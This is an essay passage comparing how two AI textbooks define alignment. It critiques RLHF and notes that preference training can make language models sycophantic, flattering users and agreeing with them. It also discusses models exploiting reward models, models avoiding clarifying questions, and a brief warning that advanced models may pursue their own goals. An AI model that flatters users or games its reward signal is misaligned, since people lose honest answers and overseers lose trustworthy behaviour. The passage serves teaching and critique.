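Jurafsky and Martin give more attention to sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter people and agree with them. Cheng and others, including Jurafsky, found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model left people less willing to accept responsibility for things they had done wrong. Preference training could easily make models more sycophantic. If raters like answers that agree with them, the reward model will reward agreement, and further optimisation will produce more of it. In the introduction, Jurafsky and Martin list preference training among the remedies for harmful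 behaviour but do not mention that it might also be a cause.

The same chapter has an exercise on sycophancy, a failure of value alignment. Students ask a model a question, tell it confidently that its answer was wrong, and see whether it changes its answer. They then design a way to measure how often this happens. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do the exercise.

Jurafsky and Martin mention deception by models only in a passage on terminology, where they list "deceive" among words that may attribute human traits to machines. They cover loss of control in one sentence, warning that sufficiently advanced language models "may pursue their own goals" and cause mass harm. They present this warning as their own view, as Prince does in his longer paragraph, but they don't explain where such goals might come from.

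### A procedure or a goal

In August 2025 Jurafsky and Martin defined model alignment as "methods designed to adjust LLMs" (large language models) to better meet people's need for helpful and harmless models. By this definition, an "aligned" model is one that has gone through instruction tuning or preference training. Russell and Norvig use alignment to mean agreement between a machine's objective and what people want, which no amount of training guarantees. A model that learned to flatter its users during preference training would be aligned by Jurafsky and Martin's definition but not by Russell and Norvig's.

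The two books also differ on what a machine should do with the preferences it learns. In an assistance game, the machine remains uncertain about what its user wants and keeps learning from her. In RLHF, developers usually collect the preferences first, often from people other than the user, and then optimise the model against a single score. They learn the objective from people instead of writing it by hand, but they treat it as known during optimisation, as in the standard model.

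A model trained this way might therefore have little reason to ask questions. Jurafsky and Martin report research by Shaikh and others which found that language models avoid asking for clarification, and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. An assistant like Robbie would ask whenever the answer was worth the trouble of asking. The language models may have learned to avoid questions from text in which people seldom ask them, or from raters who prefer an immediate answer, so the finding doesn't prove that RLHF is to blame.

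RLHF is still worth teaching. It deals with part of the King Midas problem, because nobody has to write down everything they want from a good answer. It also works well enough that companies use it in their products, whereas researchers have tested assistance games mainly in small examples and simulations. Russell and Norvig's readers learn why a machine should be unsure of its objective, while a student who has worked through Jurafsky and Martin's equations could train a small model on real preferences, look for answers that the reward model overrates, and see how the results change with β.

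Calling the third of four training stages "alignment" is a problem because a student could reasonably conclude that developers already know how to align a model and only need to do it more cheaply. Bunescu's lecture title narrows the term further, to alignment "with user intent", but a model that perfectly matched its user's intent would help a user who wanted to embezzle money.

The August 2026 introduction is a clear improvement. Jurafsky and Martin now define alignment as "the goal" of getting language models to avoid harm by acting in line with human needs and values. They add that current models still show many harms that "we don't know how to mitigate". This is much closer to Russell and Norvig's treatment, and it appears in the first chapter instead of the ninth or twelfth.

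The older meaning still appears in the same chapter, however. "Preference alignment" is still the name of a training stage, and a diagram of the four stages, 13 pages before the warning about unsolved harms, ends with a "Final Aligned LLM". "Post-trained" would be a more accurate label and would match the title of chapter 8.
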